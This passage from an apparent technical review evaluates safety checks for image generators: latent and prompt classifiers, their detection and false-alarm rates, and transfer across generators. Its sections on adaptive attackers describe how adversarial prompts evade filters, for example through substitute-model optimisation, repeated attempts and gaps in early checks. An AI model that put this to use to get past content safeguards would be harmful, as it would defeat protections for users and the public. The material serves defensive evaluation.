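The dialect versions usually keep the original prompt's nouns, so they test unfamiliar grammar and spelling more than new ways of describing a thing. If a service forbids images of dogs, a dialect version of "a dog asleep by the fire" will normally still contain "dog", so it does not test whether the check recognises "a spaniel" or a description that never names the animal.

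In an independent test of ordinary filters, Zhang and colleagues used prompts in which language models had expressed unsafe requests indirectly, for instance through metaphors. These prompts often got past a text classifier that was good at catching the computer-made strings of MMA-Diffusion. They did not test a latent check, and there seems to be no independent test of one on deliberately indirect prompts. The nearest substitute is the set of results on I2P, which suggest that in-generation checks handle indirect wording far better than Latent Guard does, although the I2P prompts were not written to hide their meaning from a check.

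The evidence on other languages has the same gap. *Going PLACES* (2026) collected prompts that mix English with other languages and compared them with English translations. A text filter missed about a quarter of the mixed-language prompts whose English translations it flagged. Kim and colleagues found that OpenAI's moderation service caught 31.9% of unsafe prompts in standard German and 24.1% in Bavarian. They left Latent Guard out of this experiment because it works only in English.

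For a generator with an English text encoder, a check that fails in other languages may do little harm, because the generator will also be poor at drawing what the user describes. Newer generators use language models that can process many languages, so their checks need to work in those languages too. InGuard's training data includes Chinese prompts, but every test in *InGuard* uses prompts produced by the same procedure as the training data. No latent check seems to have been independently tested in a language other than English.

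The same is true of unlisted concepts. Li and colleagues fitted CSTI to both concepts in their test, and Kim and colleagues don't break down Latent Guard's results by category. The existing evidence comes from the developers' own tests, such as the one in which they shortened Latent Guard's concept list. An independent version of that test would be easy to run, because T2I-RiskyPrompt labels every prompt with its category. Researchers could, for example, remove all weapons concepts from the list and measure how many prompts about weapons the check still catches at the same false-alarm rate.

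## Attackers who know the check

Most of these detection rates come from prompts written or computed before the check existed. An adaptive attacker knows the check and looks for prompts that pass it but still produce a forbidden image.

The computer-generated collections were designed to attack other targets. *AEIOU* (2024), which proposes a defence against unsafe prompts, groups attacks by what they manipulate. MMA-Diffusion manipulates the text encoder's representation, SneakyPrompt searches for wordings without sensitive words, and Ring-A-Bell and P4D search for prompts that still produce a concept developers tried to remove from the generator. The paper warns that a defence that resists one kind of attack does not necessarily resist another.

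A detection rate also describes the average prompt, while an attacker needs only one that works. Suppose that each attempt has an independent chance of 0.46% of passing a check and producing a forbidden picture. The chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

$$1-(1-0.0046)^n$$

which is 37% for 100 attempts and 90% for 500. Real attempts resemble one another, so the chance could rise more slowly, but an attacker who learns from failures could also do better.

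A service can suspend accounts that trigger many blocks, but attackers can do much of their search for working prompts elsewhere. *Safe Text-to-Image Generation* (2024), another defence paper, distinguishes white-box attackers, who have full access to the target model, from black-box attackers. It notes that attackers typically optimise prompts on a substitute model that they run themselves, then rely on those prompts also working on the target. Keeping a check secret therefore makes an attack harder but does not rule it out.

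### Old prompts on new generators

Collections of attack prompts also become outdated. *InGuard* reports the share of prompts that produced pornographic pictures on five generators with no guardrail, as labelled by an automated judge. The last column covers the paper's own pornographic prompts, which describe real pictures and were made without adversarial search.

| Generator | MMA-Diffusion | Ring-A-Bell | Descriptions of real pictures |
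|---|---|---|---|
| Z-Image-Turbo | 11.17% | 50.00% | 64.08% |
| Qwen-Image-2512 | 2.66% | 44.83% | 51.71% |
| HunyuanImage-2.1 | 25.53% | 60.34% | 76.92% |
| FLUX.2-klein | 1.24% | 52.78% | 30.50% |
| InternVL-U | 4.73% | 44.83% | 47.08% |

Ahn and Jung found that MMA-Diffusion succeeded 73.93% of the time on Stable Diffusion 1.5, although they used a different judge. The newer generators can still draw pornography, since plain descriptions succeeded 3 to 25 times as often as the MMA-Diffusion prompts. MMA-Diffusion more likely does worse on them because its attack strings depend on the text encoder they were made for. FLUX.1 fits this explanation, since it combines the type of CLIP encoder that Stable Diffusion 1.5 uses with a second encoder, and MMA-Diffusion succeeded 36.40% of the time on it.

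Ring-A-Bell has lost less of its effectiveness, possibly because more of its meaning is in readable words. OpenAI's moderation service, which reads only the text, separated Ring-A-Bell prompts from harmless ones almost perfectly but did much worse on MMA-Diffusion. However, the Ring-A-Bell pictures are much alike. By the diversity measure in *InGuard*, they amount to 12 to 16 distinct kinds, depending on the generator, compared with at least 33 for every other collection.

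Blocking attack prompts that no longer produce unsafe images is weak evidence that a check works. On FLUX.2-klein, 1,000 MMA-Diffusion prompts would produce about 12 pornographic pictures. A check could miss the 12 prompts that produce them, block the other 988 and still have a detection rate of 98.8%. Detection rates on an old collection of prompts therefore need to be reported with the collection's success rate on the same generator.

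An attacker can repeat the search for adversarial prompts on a newer text encoder, and the encoders of open generators are public. Low success rates for old prompts therefore don't show that the new generators resist attack.

### Three tests with an informed attacker

The GuardT2I, SafeGuider and DES papers each test their method against attackers with full knowledge of the generator and the defence. The tests mainly cover sexual content.

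| Method | Generator | Success without adaptation | Highest success with adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GuardT2I | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 10.20% on MMA-Diffusion | 16%, or 24% with a longer search |
| SafeGuider | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 0.46% on P4D | 1.84% |
| DES | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.52%, average of four collections | 18.31% |

The rows do not rank the methods, because the prompts, attacks and rules for counting a success differ.

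Yang and colleagues tested GuardT2I by extending the MMA-Diffusion attack to search for prompts that would both produce an unsafe picture and pass GuardT2I's check. They ran it on 100 prompts with six different weightings of the two goals. With the least weight on passing the check, 33 prompts passed and 12 produced an unsafe picture. With the most weight, 71 passed but only 9 produced one. The attack worked best at an intermediate weighting, where 62 passed and 16 produced an unsafe picture.

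GuardT2I translates a prompt's embedding back into words and compares the translation with the prompt. Its developers argue that hiding a request conflicts with passing this check, because a prompt that hides its request differs from its translation. The attack results support this argument, and the successful prompts also tended to produce poorer pictures.

But 16% probably underestimates what an informed attacker could achieve. An attacker can try all six weightings on every request. The six runs had 75 successes in total, so between 16 and 75 of the 100 requests succeeded at least once, depending on how much the runs overlapped. Doubling the length of the search, to about 30 minutes per prompt, raised the highest success rate to 24%, which suggests the original search stopped too early. The added goal also covered only GuardT2I's similarity test and ignored its word list. Yang and colleagues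 used Stable Diffusion's safety checker to decide which pictures were unsafe, so any unsafe picture it missed counted as a failed attack.

Qi and colleagues used a similar extension of MMA-Diffusion against SafeGuider, starting from the P4D prompts. Without SafeGuider, 87.22% of the prompts succeeded. The miss rates they report for text checks on P4D are all consistent with a set of 218 prompts, so adapting the attack to SafeGuider seems to have raised the number of successes from one to four. With so few successes, the attack's true success rate could be between about 0.5% and 4.6%.

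One of their settings suggests that the search was weak. When its only goal was to pass SafeGuider, with no need for an unsafe picture, just 7.34% of the prompts passed. More than 99% of ordinary captions pass, so a good search should nearly always succeed at this, if only by turning the prompt into a harmless sentence. This setting had only one goal, so its low success rate can't come from a conflict between goals, which is how Qi and colleagues explain the low rates. The search may have been too restricted in what it could change, or its output may have resembled SafeGuider's training data, which included about 1,600 MMA-Diffusion prompts. An attack that produces fluent text would be a better test.

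The 1.84% is also based on counting every flagged prompt as stopped. SafeGuider normally rewrites flagged prompts and generates a picture anyway, and on the unadapted P4D prompts about 17% of the detected nudity remained after rewriting. The result therefore applies to an operator who refuses flagged prompts, and the complete system may let more through.

For DES, the method that retrains the text encoder, Ahn and Jung separate three levels of threat: explicit prompts from people with no access to the model, attack prompts carried over from elsewhere, and attacks optimised with full access. The four full-access attacks they tested succeeded 6.47% of the time on average, against 75.74% on the unprotected generator. Comparing the 6.47% with the 0.52% for fixed collections is misleading because the two averages cover different attacks.

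Some of the full-access tests also seem less adaptive than their label suggests. Ring-A-Bell succeeded 0.93% of the time as a fixed collection of prompts and never with full access, even though an attacker with full access could have reused the old prompts. For several competing methods, the results for MMA-Diffusion and Ring-A-Bell are identical in both tests. Those methods change the denoiser, while the two attacks search mainly through the text encoder, so full access gave the attacks nothing new to adapt to. The most informative result is for UDA, a third attack, which succeeded 95.78% of the time on the unprotected generator and 18.31% of the time against DES.

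Ahn and Jung also tested a version of Stable Diffusion that edits a picture supplied by the user. Attackers with full access succeeded against DES 26.23% of the time when they could alter both the text and the picture, and 18.03% of the time when they could alter only the text. A detector flagged 13% to 18% of the supplied pictures as unsafe before any editing, so DES did not cause all of these failures. Still, a supplied picture bypasses the text encoder, so a check that reads only the prompt embedding can't detect changes to the picture.

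### Methods with results on fixed test sets

The main results for Latent Guard, InGuard, FlowGuard and CSTI come from fixed test sets. Liu and colleagues tested Latent Guard on adversarial prompts, but nobody had optimised those prompts to evade it. FlowGuard's scores come from human-labelled pictures, and CSTI's detection rates come from the eight prompt collections in the comparison by Li and colleagues. Neither set of results measures how well the check would do against someone who optimises prompts to evade it.

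*InGuard* measures the whole system's safety on 10,000 prompts that its developers generated with their own procedure. The paper leaves adversarial rewriting to future work and connects the problem to SAGE, the component that corrects risky prompts. SAGE runs only on prompts that the classifier has flagged, so an attacker who fools the classifier also bypasses SAGE, leaving only the third component, the latent detector.

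### Is an unsafe picture harder to hide?

There is a good argument that a check on the forming picture should be harder to evade than a check on the prompt. An attacker gets past a prompt check by finding a text that scores as harmless but leads the denoiser to a forbidden picture. Such a text can exist whenever the check discards information that the denoiser uses. A check on the image latent examines the picture the attacker wants. If the finished picture shows a naked body, the latent must encode that body before the decoder turns it into pixels, however the prompt was worded.

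An attacker who can only type a prompt also has less direct control over the latent. Attacks on ordinary image classifiers often adjust individual pixels, but a prompt affects the latent only through the text encoder and the denoiser. If the service chooses the seed, the prompt has to work with noise that the attacker could not predict.

Each attempt also takes longer, though not long enough to stop a determined attacker. Li and colleagues took 0.79 seconds to reach step 15 of 50 on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 23.5 seconds on Z-Image. At those speeds, 1,000 attempts using one graphics card would take 13 minutes on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and six and a half hours on Z-Image.

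The argument's weak point is that a picture can contain forbidden content that the classifier does not recognise. InGuard's latent detector learned its features from a public image classifier, so it may inherit some of that classifier's mistakes. Attackers can also practise on the public classifier as an approximate substitute for the detector, although the detector's later safety training makes the two less alike.

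Stable Diffusion's safety checker, an image classifier, can miss many unsafe pictures even when nobody has adapted the prompts to it. In Qi and colleagues' tests, it passed 53.09% of the MMA-Diffusion prompts and 28.75% of the P4D prompts. The tests count every prompt in a hostile collection as unsafe, so some of those pictures were probably harmless. The checker also passed 93.64% of the Ring-A-Bell prompts on non-sexual themes, which it was not built to detect. Yang and colleagues cite a success rate above 85.48%, from the MMA-Diffusion paper, for deliberate attacks on the same checker. One version of that attack also alters an input picture, so the rate may not apply to attackers who can only enter text.

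InGuard's detector leaves another gap because it decides about halfway through generation, before some details of the image are settled. Deciding early reduced accuracy only slightly on ordinary test prompts, but an adaptive attacker would look for prompts that the early check gets wrong. The operator can narrow this gap by also checking the finished picture, which loses the computation saved by stopping early only for requests that the first check missed.

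The argument also applies less well to CSTI and Wukong, because the activations they use reflect the prompt as well as the picture. An unsafe picture may therefore not get a high score, even though its latent must contain unsafe content.

A latent check probably makes an attack harder, especially alongside a prompt check, since the attacker then has to pass both and still get the picture they want. The tests of GuardT2I and SafeGuider support this indirectly, because prompts that passed the check became less likely to produce unsafe pictures. But these tests, like the test of DES, targeted text-side defences. A direct test would give the attacker the latent detector's parameters, use new seeds for every attempt, and have people judge the finished pictures, so that an image classifier's mistakes could not hide a successful attack.

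## Moving a check to another generator

Many services replace their generator from time to time or run several at once. A trained latent check usually can't move to a new generator unchanged, because each generator represents the same content with different numbers.

### The same concept in different coordinates

The check often cannot accept input from the new generator because the dimensions differ. IGD's classifier reads the whole noise estimate, which has 16,384 numbers for a 512-pixel picture in Stable Diffusion 1.5. Stable Diffusion 3.5 has 16 latent channels instead of four, so its estimate for a 1,024-pixel picture has 262,144 numbers. Text encoders also produce vectors of different lengths, and denoisers differ in their layers and channels.

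A check can fail on another generator even if both generators' latents have the same shape. Suppose generator A represents a picture with two numbers, (3, 1) for a dog and (1, 3) for a library, and a check blocks dogs by rejecting any picture whose first number is above 2. If generator B uses the same two numbers in the opposite order, the check will block the library and accept the dog.

The concept is still just as readable on B, but the check needs new weights. If $z'=Rz$ for an invertible matrix $R$, a check that computes the score $w\cdot z$ on A gives the same score on B with the weights $w'=(R^{-1})^{\top}w$:

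$$w'\cdot z'=w^{\top}R^{-1}Rz=w\cdot z$$

Real generators are not related by a known matrix, so a developer has to learn the new weights from examples.

### Refitting the check

CSTI needs 600 prompts for each generator and concept, of which 144 are for the concept and 456 are harmless. Running them to step 15 would take about 8 minutes on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and nearly four hours on Z-Image, at the speeds Li and colleagues measured. The labels describe the prompts, so a developer can reuse them on the next generator. A second concept needs only 144 more runs if the developer keeps the activations from the harmless prompts.

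The developer also has to choose which layer the check reads. Li and colleagues use the middle of the denoiser on the older Stable Diffusion models, block 11 on Stable Diffusion 3.5, and layer 14 on Z-Image. Finding a good layer takes further testing, because a poor choice can more than halve the detection rate.

InGuard's prompt classifier is also easy to refit, because the same labelled prompts only need to pass through the new text encoder. Its latent detector requires much more work, because the developer has to repeat both training phases. The first phase uses up to 800,000 encoded photographs, and the second uses 5,000 to 50,000 latents from the new generator, labelled according to the pictures they lead to. Those labels can't be reused, because another generator produces different pictures from the same prompts.

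The preparation times in *InGuard* imply that one graphics card would take 2.9 days to produce 50,000 examples with Z-Image-Turbo and 16.3 days with HunyuanImage-2.1. Using only 5,000 examples cuts this time by 90%, but the average F1 score falls from 92.87 to 90.18 on Z-Image-Turbo and from 87.66 to 82.24 on FLUX.2-klein. An automated judge supplies the labels, so people don't have to inspect every picture. Its accuracy was above 98% in a manual audit of about 1,000 pictures.

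### Translating every latent into a picture

FlowGuard avoids most of this work because its classifier takes rough pictures as input instead of latents. A dog should be recognisable as a dog whichever generator produced the picture, so for a new generator the developer fits only the linear map and leaves the classifier unchanged.

Fitting the map requires only latents from the new generator and the pictures its decoder makes from them, with no safety labels. As few as 100 of these pairs can be enough, because each picture provides thousands of positions to fit the map to. Yang and colleagues used 2,000 pairs per generator in their experiments. The fit is a least-squares problem with no false minima where training could get stuck.

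The translation produces blurred pictures whose colours differ from those of the full decoder. The classifier must therefore tolerate distortions that vary between generators.

Yang and colleagues trained the classifier on about 23,100 labelled generations from five generators, then tested it on those five and on four others. The table gives the results at step 20 of 50. The paper calls the detection rate "recall".

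| Generator | Used to train the classifier | Detection rate | Precision | F1 score | False-alarm rate (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PixArt | Yes | 93.5% | 84.9% | 0.89 | 21% |
| FLUX.1 | Yes | 91.7% | 87.7% | 0.90 | 10% |
| FLUX.2 | Yes | 89.7% | 82.5% | 0.86 | 16% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Yes | 89.0% | 86.9% | 0.88 | 18% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | Yes | 88.4% | 91.7% | 0.90 | 8% |
| Qwen-Image | No | 87.1% | 88.7% | 0.88 | 28% |
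| Z-Image | No | 84.8% | 89.9% | 0.87 | 8% |
| SDXL | No | 66.0% | 83.0% | 0.74 | 16% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | No | 65.0% | 85.5% | 0.74 | 8% |

The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and the detection rate, so it is closer to the lower of the two than an ordinary average is. For SDXL, the average is 0.745 and the F1 score is 0.735. The difference grows as the two rates move apart. With a precision of 1 and a detection rate of 0.1, the average is 0.55 but the F1 score is 0.18.

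FlowGuard has an F1 score of 0.74 but misses about a third of the unsafe pictures from SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3.5. The paper lists 300 unsafe test pictures for SDXL and 438 for Stable Diffusion 3.5, so these rates would mean about 102 and 153 misses. The published scores are more consistent with smaller test sets, with 96 misses out of 282 for SDXL and 79 out of 226 for Stable Diffusion 3.5.

The F1 score also leaves out harmless pictures that the check correctly accepts. The paper doesn't give false-alarm rates, but they follow from its other scores. If a share $\pi$ of the test pictures is unsafe, the errors consist of misses and false alarms, so an accuracy of $A$ means

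$$1-A=\pi(1-R)+\pi R\,\frac{1-P}{P}$$

This gives $\pi$, and dividing the last term by $1-\pi$ gives the false-alarm rate. For SDXL, with an accuracy of 0.745, $\pi$ is 0.54 and the false-alarm rate is 16%.

FlowGuard misses more unsafe pictures on the new generators because its classifier separates safe and unsafe pictures less well there, not because its threshold is badly placed. At the same false-alarm rate of 8%, it detected 88.4% of unsafe pictures from Stable Diffusion 3 and 65.0% from Stable Diffusion 3.5. At 16%, it detected 89.7% from FLUX.2 and 66.0% from SDXL. Lowering the threshold would catch more unsafe pictures but would also block more harmless ones.

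FlowGuard flagged 28% of the harmless Qwen-Image pictures, even though its F1 score on that generator looks good. About 71% of the Qwen-Image test pictures are unsafe, so even a check that flagged every picture would have an F1 score of 0.83. Z-Image is the only one of the four new generators on which FlowGuard worked about as well as on its training generators.

It is unclear why SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3.5 are harder. Similarity to a training generator doesn't seem to be enough, since Stable Diffusion 3.5 is a later version of Stable Diffusion 3, which had the highest F1 score. The linear map may lose more detail on these two generators, or their pictures may look less like the training pictures. If the detection rate recovered when the same classifier was run on pictures from the full decoder at step 20, the linear map would be the problem.

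### Three detectors on five generators

Li and colleagues compared how three other in-generation checks perform on different generators. The table gives detection rates at a 5% false-alarm rate, first averaged over nudity and violence, then for MMA-Diffusion alone.

| Detector and prompts | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | SDXL | Stable Diffusion 3.5 | Z-Image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
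| CSTI, average | 94.9% | 94.8% | 94.8% | 92.4% | 95.8% |
| IGD, average | 90.8% | 87.1% | 83.8% | 75.9% | 79.8% |
| Wukong, average | 84.2% | 86.9% | 80.0% | 77.6% | 76.2% |
| CSTI, MMA-Diffusion | 95.6% | 90.3% | 92.2% | 78.4% | 92.9% |
| IGD, MMA-Diffusion | 93.8% | 87.9% | 72.6% | 59.3% | 36.9% |
| Wukong, MMA-Diffusion | 84.7% | 77.9% | 81.9% | 70.5% | 96.3% |

IGD's decline looks like a failure to transfer, but it is one only if Li and colleagues moved a trained detector to each generator instead of training a new one. They refitted CSTI for every generator. For the other detectors, they mention only adaptations to each architecture and don't say which ones they retrained.

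IGD was almost certainly retrained for at least some generators. Its original network can't accept the larger noise estimates from SDXL, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Z-Image. Shrinking the estimates to fit would not make the numbers mean what they did in the original training, so without retraining, IGD should flag unsafe and harmless requests about equally often, at about 5% of each. But it caught at least 36% of the unsafe prompts in every collection on every generator.

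Wukong must also have changed. It reuses weights from a cross-attention layer in the denoisers of the older Stable Diffusion models and SDXL. Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Z-Image have no exact equivalent of that layer because their transformers process text and image tokens together.

The averages therefore probably fell because IGD and Wukong suit the newer generators less well, even after retraining. For IGD, one likely reason is the larger input. Yang and colleagues trained the original on 2,800 examples, and a network with 16 times as many inputs can more easily learn accidental patterns from so few. Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Z-Image also use flow matching, so their denoisers predict a velocity instead of the noise that IGD was designed to read. More training data should help if the input size is the cause, but might not if the velocity is a poorer signal.

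CSTI's results show that the newer denoisers still contain information that separates the two groups of prompts. Its average varied by 3.4 points, compared with 14.9 for IGD. Part of this advantage may come from tuning, because Li and colleagues chose CSTI's layer for each architecture and don't say whether they tuned IGD and Wukong similarly.

A small difference in a check's score between two generators is weak evidence that it works better on one of them. Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5 have the same architecture and text encoder, yet IGD's average fell by 3.8 points between them and Wukong's rose by 2.7.

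IGD's fall from 93.8% to 36.9% on MMA-Diffusion is far too large for that explanation. In the *InGuard* tests, however, only about 11% of the MMA-Diffusion prompts produced pornographic pictures on Z-Image-Turbo, a faster version of Z-Image. If the full model behaves similarly, some of IGD's apparent misses could be correct decisions about harmless pictures. Wukong flagged 96.3% of the same prompts, possibly because it relies more on the prompt than on the picture.

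Architecture alone doesn't explain the other results either. On Li and colleagues' Custom collection, Wukong fell from 80.9% on Stable Diffusion 1.4 to 48.3% on Z-Image, although it rose on MMA-Diffusion. IGD rose from 77.3% to 82.9% on violent I2P prompts. To separate these effects, researchers would have to label the pictures from each generator and report how they retrained each detector.

No published study compares refitting a check with using FlowGuard's shared classifier. Yang and colleagues left IGD and Wukong out of FlowGuard's tests, citing unavailable data and difficulty using them across models, and Li and colleagues left out FlowGuard. The Stable Diffusion 3.5 scores, 92.4% for CSTI and 65.0% for FlowGuard, are not comparable because CSTI's is based on flagged prompts and FlowGuard's on unsafe pictures. Until the two approaches have been compared, an operator could measure FlowGuard's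 detection rate on a few hundred labelled pictures before using it as a temporary check on a new generator, and refit a dedicated check if that rate is as low as on SDXL.

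## False alarms on harmless requests

On Qwen-Image, FlowGuard flagged 28% of the harmless pictures, but its F1 score still looked good. A check that flags more of everything also catches more unsafe requests, so it can seem to generalise without recognising forbidden content any better.

Suppose a service receives a million requests, 1% of them unsafe. Its check detects 52% of the unsafe requests, which was Latent Guard's detection rate on Ring-A-Bell's nudity prompts in the comparison by Li and colleagues, and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones. It would catch 5,200 unsafe requests, miss 4,800 and flag 49,500 harmless ones, so fewer than one in ten flagged requests would be unsafe.

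If a share $\pi$ of requests is unsafe, the detection rate is $D$ and the false-alarm rate is $F$, the share of flags that are right is

$$\frac{\pi D}{\pi D+(1-\pi)F}$$

The table compares this check with three others on the same million requests.

| Check | Unsafe requests caught | Harmless requests flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52% detection, 5% false alarms | 5,200 | 49,500 | 9.5% |
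| Perfect detection, 5% false alarms | 10,000 | 49,500 | 16.8% |
| 52% detection, 0.5% false alarms | 5,200 | 4,950 | 51.2% |
| Flags 52% of requests at random | 5,200 | 514,800 | 1.0% |

The random check has the same detection rate as the original one. If 1% of requests are unsafe, as assumed here, even a check that caught all of them would be wrong in five of every six flags, because harmless requests are so much more common. The unsafe share could be much higher for a service under attack. If it were 20%, 72% of the original check's flags would be right.

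### Harmless requests close to a forbidden category

False alarms mostly affect people whose requests resemble forbidden ones. A nurse might want a diagram of a wound, an art teacher a nude in the style of Titian, and a historian a battlefield after the fighting. Whether blocking these is an error depends on the service's rules. *InGuard* labels a picture as gore if it shows any blood or a skeleton, and as pornography if it shows nipples. A check that blocked all three requests could therefore score perfectly under those labels and still be useless to a hospital or museum.

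*OVERT* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) collects 4,600 harmless prompts that sound dangerous, in nine categories including violence, sexual content, privacy and copyright. One prompt asks for a tutorial on destroying infrastructure with fireworks in the game Minecraft. None of the categories is specifically medical, artistic or historical, although the definition of sexual content excludes sex education.

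A language model wrote most of the prompts by adapting harmless questions that other language models tend to refuse. The same model then removed prompts it judged harmful. In a human audit of 100 prompts per category, more than 92% of those the model had passed were harmless. Finally, Cheng and colleagues submitted each prompt eight times to another model, Chameleon-7B, and kept those it refused often enough, so the collection is much harder than ordinary harmless traffic.

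The test covered five systems that used ordinary filters, not latent-space guardrails. It ran them on OVERT-mini, a sample of 200 harmless prompts per category, and on 1,785 harmful counterparts. In the last column, a harmful prompt counts as ending safely if the system refuses it or draws something harmless.

| System | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts that ended safely |
|---|---|---|
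| Stable Diffusion 3.5 with an image checker | 2.0% | 19.5% |
| DALL-E 3, programming interface | 18.5% | 67.4% |
| Imagen 3 | 29.1% | 57.5% |
| FLUX1.1-Pro | 35.9% | 62.2% |
| DALL-E 3, web version | 51.7% | 82.5% |

Cheng and colleagues found that models that refused more harmless prompts also tended to handle harmful ones more safely, with a rank correlation of 0.898, where 1 would mean identical rankings. But DALL-E 3, used through its programming interface, handled harmful prompts more safely than Imagen 3 or FLUX1.1-Pro while refusing fewer harmless ones.

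### CSTI on OVERT-mini

Li and colleagues used 200 of the 1,800 OVERT-mini prompts to adapt the trainable detectors, and tested all seven detectors on the other 1,600. The table gives the false-alarm rates on two generators.

| Detector | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Stable Diffusion 3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 38.43% | 38.43% |
| GuardT2I | 32.50% | 26.13% |
| Wukong | 20.38% | 18.21% |
| Latent Guard | 16.38% | 14.20% |
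| IGD | 15.78% | 16.24% |
| Detect-and-Guide | 7.78% | 8.11% |
| CSTI | 5.27% | 8.25% |

CSTI's false-alarm rates are low for such difficult prompts, but the paper gives no detection rates for the adapted detectors. Since OVERT-mini contains only harmless prompts, a detector that flagged nothing would have a false-alarm rate of 0%. Adapting a detector to 200 of these prompts could teach it to treat harmful prompts in the same style as safe. Running the adapted detectors on OVERT's harmful counterparts to these prompts would show whether this happened.

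Most of the prompts are also easier for CSTI than for a general filter. CSTI checks only for nudity and violence, which correspond to two of the nine categories. A prompt about James Bond's driving record, one of OVERT's privacy examples, resembles neither. If the 1,600 prompts are spread evenly over the categories, about 356 are close to CSTI's two concepts. All of CSTI's roughly 84 false alarms on Stable Diffusion 1.4 could be among these 356, which would make the false-alarm rate for them about 24%. Results by category would show whether this is the case. Latent Guard and the text classifier may compare poorly with CSTI partly because they check for more kinds of content.

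Some of the flags may be right. Based on the audit, up to 8% of the prompts in a category may not be harmless. Three image-reading models also classified 5% to 11% of the pictures from OVERT-mini as harmful, depending on the system.

### InGuard compared with external filters

Alibaba's researchers tested the full InGuard system on RevGen, the benchmark of 10,000 prompts they had made from descriptions of real pictures. Of these, 2,400 call for pornography, 2,104 for gore and 2,499 for one of the five controlled characters, which leaves at least 2,997 that call for none of them.

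Many of the harmless prompts are deliberately similar to prohibited ones. Some contain copyrighted characters that the service allows, such as Luffy, or a controlled character's companions, such as Patrick Star from SpongeBob. Others describe lookalikes or people in ordinary swimwear. To limit near-copies, the researchers grouped similar prompts and took only a limited number from each group.

The researchers compared InGuard with an external text classifier and an image classifier working together, and counted blocked requests as safe. They measured disturbance only on requests where both the prompt and the unprotected generator's picture were safe. Such a request counted as disturbed if the guardrail blocked it, or if the original picture matched the prompt but the new one didn't.

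| Generator | Ended safely, external filters | Ended safely, InGuard | Disturbed, external filters | Disturbed, InGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z-Image-Turbo | 98.18% | 98.23% | 9.93% | 2.63% |
| Qwen-Image-2512 | 98.76% | 98.78% | 10.63% | 4.52% |
| HunyuanImage-2.1 | 97.90% | 97.90% | 9.33% | 3.51% |
| FLUX.2-klein | 97.02% | 98.59% | 10.05% | 2.81% |
| InternVL-U | 97.86% | 98.15% | 9.45% | 3.14% |

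InGuard's safety rate was 97.9% to 98.8%, similar to the external filters' 97.0% to 98.8%. It disturbed 2.6% to 4.5% of harmless requests, compared with 9.3% to 10.6% for the filters. In the example with a million requests, InGuard would disturb 26,000 to 45,000 harmless requests and the filters 92,000 to 105,000. Both ranges should be lower in real traffic, which contains fewer borderline prompts than RevGen.

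However, the two systems used different blocking thresholds. The external text classifier blocks a prompt at sexual level 3, whereas InGuard blocks only at level 5 and sends levels 3 and 4 to SAGE for correction. If a classifier mistakes a swimwear prompt (level 2) for level 3, the external system blocks it, but InGuard lets generation proceed. An operator could also set the external text classifier to block only at level 5 and leave the rest to the image classifier, but the researchers did not test this. Some of InGuard's advantage may therefore come from its more lenient threshold.

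The experiment doesn't show which component reduced the disturbance. The latent detector probably wasn't responsible, because on its own it disturbed more requests than the image classifier did on all five generators (5.5% to 9.4%, against 4.0% to 8.8%). A better prompt classifier, the higher blocking threshold and correction instead of refusal could each have contributed.

Oddly, the latent detector alone disturbed more requests than the complete system that contains it, probably because the two rates cover different requests. The system's rate excludes risky prompts that happened to produce a safe picture, while the detector's rate may include them. This group is large. InGuard's prompt classifier flagged 35% to 47% of all requests for which the unprotected generator drew a safe picture, but at most 6.56% of harmless prompts. A service that judges only the picture would count many of these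 flags as false alarms too.

The training and test prompts also come from the same pipeline. This does not obviously favour InGuard, since it also helps the external classifiers, which the researchers trained on RevGen data too. But both systems could disturb harmless requests more often when real users write the prompts.

The choice of detector can change the balance between misses and false alarms, even when the pipeline and generator stay the same. On Z-Image-Turbo, a small version of the latent detector and the larger one the researchers chose had almost the same average F1 score (92.66 and 92.87). The larger one detected more of the risks (95.59%, compared with 92.45% for the small one) but also disturbed more harmless requests (9.40%, compared with 6.18%).

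### Returning an altered picture

Qi and colleagues report that SafeGuider, which rewrites the prompts it flags, generated a picture for 100% of harmless prompts. Safe Latent Diffusion also reached 100%, as would any method that always returns a picture. This measure doesn't show whether users got the picture they asked for.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Disciplined Diffusion*, avoid refusals by blurring part of the picture. They also want to give attackers less information, since a refusal tells an attacker that the last prompt failed. Their method, built on Stable Diffusion 1.4, has four steps:

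1. A small network transforms the prompt's CLIP vector. The system then finds the 11 most similar vectors among stored harmful prompts and the 11 most similar among stored harmless ones.
2. A classifier uses the prompt's closeness to the two groups to decide whether to flag it. If it doesn't, the user gets the ordinary picture.
3. For a flagged prompt, the system generates the picture without showing it, and divides its latent into patches. It adds noise to one patch at a time, decodes the result and measures how much less the picture resembles the harmful concepts.
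4. It blurs the patches where the noise reduced the resemblance most.

On a service that forbids dogs, the user might get a library with a blurred patch under the table. Using 11 neighbours can prevent some false alarms. For example, when a prompt described a man licking a woman's hair, the closest stored concept was explicit, but the system correctly left the picture unchanged.

When the classifier flags a harmless prompt, the method will usually blur part of the picture. It sets the blurring cut-off separately for each picture by splitting the patches into a high-scoring and a low-scoring group. Unless every patch has the same score, some will be in the high-scoring group, even if nothing in the picture is harmful. The false alarm also requires extra computation, because the system has to finish the picture and then decode it again for every patch.

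Zhang and colleagues do not report how many harmless prompts the classifier flags. On ordinary COCO captions, the average CLIP score fell only from 24.56 to 24.45, but the drop could be this small even if a few pictures were badly damaged. These captions also include few of the hard cases.

The evidence on unsafe prompts is mixed. The full method removed 99.5% of the nudity detected on one set of SneakyPrompt attacks in the main results, but 92.8% in a later experiment. In a third experiment, between 14% and 24% of adversarial prompts still produced an image that Stable Diffusion's safety checker flagged as harmful. The printed examples also show figures wearing clothes, which blurring alone cannot produce, so they may come from a different system than the one described.

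Zhang and colleagues write that refusals are a problem because existing filters can have a false-alarm rate "as high as 99%". They cite two filters, Stable Diffusion's image checker and the public text classifier from Li and colleagues' comparison, but don't say which one reached 99% or on which images. Their only support for the figure is a citation to the 2024 paper on SafeGen, a method that changes the generator to suppress sexual content.

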